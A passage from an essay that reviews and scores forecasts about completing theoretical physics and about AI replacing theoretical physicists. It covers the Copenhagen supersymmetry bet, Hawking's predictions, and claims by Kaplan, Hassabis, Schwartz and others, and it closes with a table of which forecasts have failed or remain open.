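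Gerard 't Hooft had signed "No" because he thought supersymmetry would itself need an explanation, according to Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet*. Hawking hadn't signed, but he told the gathering in 2016 that he would have voted "No" too. He said this with hindsight, and his favourite theory in 1980 had been supersymmetric.

Individual physicists lost similar bets. In 2009, Frank Wilczek bet Garrett Lisi $1,000 that the LHC would detect a partner particle by July 2015. He conceded in August 2016, after a one-year extension, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016). Tommaso Dorigo writes on Science 2.0 that he won $1,000 betting against new physics at the LHC.

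The same lack of new particles decided all these bets, so they count as roughly one failed forecast. The forecast wasn't very bad. The usual score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If we read the 20 signatures out of 44 as a 45% chance, the Copenhagen group scored about 0.21, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. But a signature isn't really a probability. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who signed "Yes", says in Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet* that he joined the bet in a restaurant because of the "jovial atmosphere".

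### Will AI replace theoretical physicists?

Jared Kaplan, one of Arkani-Hamed's students, left physics in 2019 and co-founded Anthropic. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk for CERN, Kaplan (2024) called it plausible that AI would be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade.

In January 2026 he gave an earlier date, telling Wolchover there was "like a 50% chance" that within two or three years theoretical physicists "will mostly be replaced with AI". He expected AI to write papers as good as Witten's or Arkani-Hamed's "pretty autonomously". He also thought ten-year plans for particle physics were rather irrelevant, because by then AI would be building any collider under construction.

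The best reply accepts Kaplan's view of the technology and disputes what would follow. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on a physics blog, supposes that AI can reliably write papers that physicists like as much as Witten's, and considers three meanings of "replace":

- **Universities stop employing theorists.** Universities want people who can win grants, which AI systems can't apply for. Governments might cite AI as a reason to cut funding, but they could do that long before AI was good enough.
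- **Theorists let AI do most of their work.** This is more plausible. It would spread unevenly, because some subfields would reward it and others would forbid it.
- **Outsiders with AI leave theorists nothing to do.** Rich enthusiasts might flood a few subjects with good papers, but mainly subjects they had heard of.

If Kaplan means that AI will take physicists' jobs, his 50% has to cover two uncertain steps: AI has to become good enough in time, and institutions then have to replace people with it. A 70% chance of each, for example, would give about 50%. But 70% looks far too high for the second step within three years, since many theorists have permanent posts. Kaplan's forecast is much easier to defend if he means only the quality of papers.

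According to Chua, Matthew Schwartz predicted in March 2026 that LLMs would surpass human intelligence in five years. He measured intelligence by the number of parameters, which he said was growing about tenfold a year. Growth can't have been that fast for long, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and six years of tenfold growth would have produced a model a million times larger. No developer has described a model close to that size.

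He also claimed that AI could give us "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one" by raising everybody's ability. If ability follows a bell curve and Einstein was one in ten billion, raising everyone's ability by about 1.6 standard deviations would be enough. But nobody knows whether the curve holds that far from the average, and 10,000 physicists of Einstein's ability would still have to share the same few colliders.

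Several sceptics doubt that AI can choose good problems. Matthew Ginsberg told the same meeting that LLMs give "the consensus response to hard questions", whereas the best physicists depart from the consensus. Wolf similarly prefers a "B student" who questions what everyone else missed to an A+ student who can answer everything. But Ginsberg and Schwartz agreed that AI might learn to ask good questions within ten years. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, told Wolchover that chatbots make mistakes, that students lean on them too much, and that "AI is making people worse at physics".

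Steven Weinberg had a different reason for doubt. He told the New York Times writer whose article Deccan Herald carried that if people weren't clever enough to understand a final theory, they wouldn't be clever enough to design a computer that could find it. That doesn't follow, because programmers have for decades written chess programs that can beat them.

### Will AI find a new theory?

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch what he would think if "GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity" and could explain how it had done it and why it had chosen the problem, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*. Deutsch agreed that this would count as general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* took the question as a suggestion that language models might solve quantum gravity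 in just a few years. But the question was hypothetical, and neither man gave a date or a probability, so the exchange can't be scored as a forecast.

Deutsch's reasons make this a high standard. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* quotes him as saying that thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that science begins with seeing a problem. Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity would therefore fail Altman's test even if it were correct, because Chandrasekaran chose the problem himself and gave Astra the calculations to do.

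Demis Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to make a discovery like Einstein's. In an interview quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said AI systems were "still pretty far away" from that kind of invention. In May 2026 he expected human-level AI "around 2030, plus or minus a year", according to the news site Mentat. If he still includes such discoveries in his definition of AGI, he expects that by about 2031 there will be a system that could have discovered relativity.

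Witten was more cautious around 2020, when he told the same New York Times writer that a machine for finding a theory of everything might exist in the next century.

Most of the people giving short timelines have a commercial interest in them. Kaplan, Altman and Hassabis help run companies that sell AI and need investors. Schwartz gets free computing from Anthropic. Ginsberg's doubts are somewhat more credible because he works for Google DeepMind. The 4gravitons blogger has done paid work for a donor whose foundation is trying to build an AI physicist, so his scepticism also goes somewhat against his interests. Academic physicists have the opposite interest, because their jobs are at stake.

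Kaplan can be sincere despite his stake in AI. He says he changed careers because he expected AI to progress faster than almost any field of science ever had, and the change has worked out well for him. But his example is subject to selection bias, because journalists seldom interview people who left physics for a technology that failed.

### Which forecasts can be scored

| What it predicts | Forecast | Due | Status in late 2026 |
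|---|---|---|---|
| Automated calculation | Max Tegmark, around 2020: machine learning as essential to physics as mathematics | About 2030 | Open, but on course in much of theory |
| Automated calculation | Michael Douglas, 2025: AI assistants for mathematics "truly useful" | Next few years | Already right |
| Replacement | Hawking, 1980: computers may take over | Soon after 2000 | Missed |
| Replacement | Kaplan, 2026: 50% chance | January 2028 to January 2029 | Open |
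| New theory | Hawking, 1980 and 1998: 50% chance each time | 2000 and 2018 | Missed twice |
| New theory | Hassabis, 2026: AGI, if it includes discoveries like Einstein's | 2029–2031 | Open |
| Confirmed theory | Copenhagen "Yes" side: supersymmetry at the LHC | 2010, then 2016 | Missed |
| Confirmed theory | Kaku, 2002: a Nobel Prize for a unified theory | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Confirmed theory | Metaculus, 2025: 11.7% chance of a string theory prize | 2050 | Open |

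Douglas made his forecast in *AI in math and theoretical physics*, a talk at Harvard in March 2025. He guessed that few people in his audience used AI in their regular work. Within eighteen months, several leading theorists were using AI in their daily work. The Yale physicist Sarah Demers says in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) that the newest LLMs are "massively speeding up calculations" in theoretical physics.

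Douglas also expected research in the mathematical sciences to change between 2025 and 2035 much as chess programs did between 1994 and 2004, when they went from the level of a weak master to superhuman. The comparison suits proofs and calculations better than new theories. Games have "a very well-defined notion of success", as the MIT physicist Jesse Thaler told the same New York Times writer, but nobody has defined success for physical laws in that way.

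Kaplan's forecast needs a clearer definition before its deadline. Researchers could count theory jobs to test whether AI has replaced theorists in the ordinary sense. To test the claim about quality, they could give specialists a set of new anonymized papers, some by leading theorists and some by AI working alone, and ask which they would rather have written. Even then, one result couldn't prove a 50% forecast wrong. The forecast would score 0.25 whatever the outcome, as Hawking's did.

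### What old failures say about automation

Hawking's two misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that his 50% estimate was right both times or that the true chance in each period was only 5%. The probability of two misses is 25% if his estimate was right and about 90% if the true chance was 5%, so the misses should raise our confidence in the 5% figure from 50% to 78%.

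Forecasts that physics will be completed also depend on different facts from forecasts that AI will do physicists' work. The physicists who lost the Copenhagen bet were wrong about which particles the LHC could make, and no amount of skill at calculation would have made it produce supersymmetric ones. Whether AI can do a theorist's calculations depends on the AI's abilities, which researchers can test every few months.

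Old forecasts about computers are a better comparison. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later worked on BACON, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Kaplan's forecast and Hawking's remark about computers taking over could also turn out to be right but too early.

Born is supposed to have made his forecast just after Dirac's success with the electron, and Hawking gave his lecture months after the Nobel Prize for the electroweak theory. Both expected physicists to solve the next problem as they had solved the last one. People who expect AI to move quickly from calculating to inventing theories may be making the same mistake, because success at calculating is only limited evidence that AI can invent theories.

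A forecast that AI will give us a confirmed theory of quantum gravity must account for progress in both AI and experiments. Someone might give AI a 70% chance of writing down the correct theory by 2035. If they give experimenters only a 5% chance of confirming any theory of quantum gravity by then, they can't give AI more than a 5% chance of producing a confirmed one by that date.
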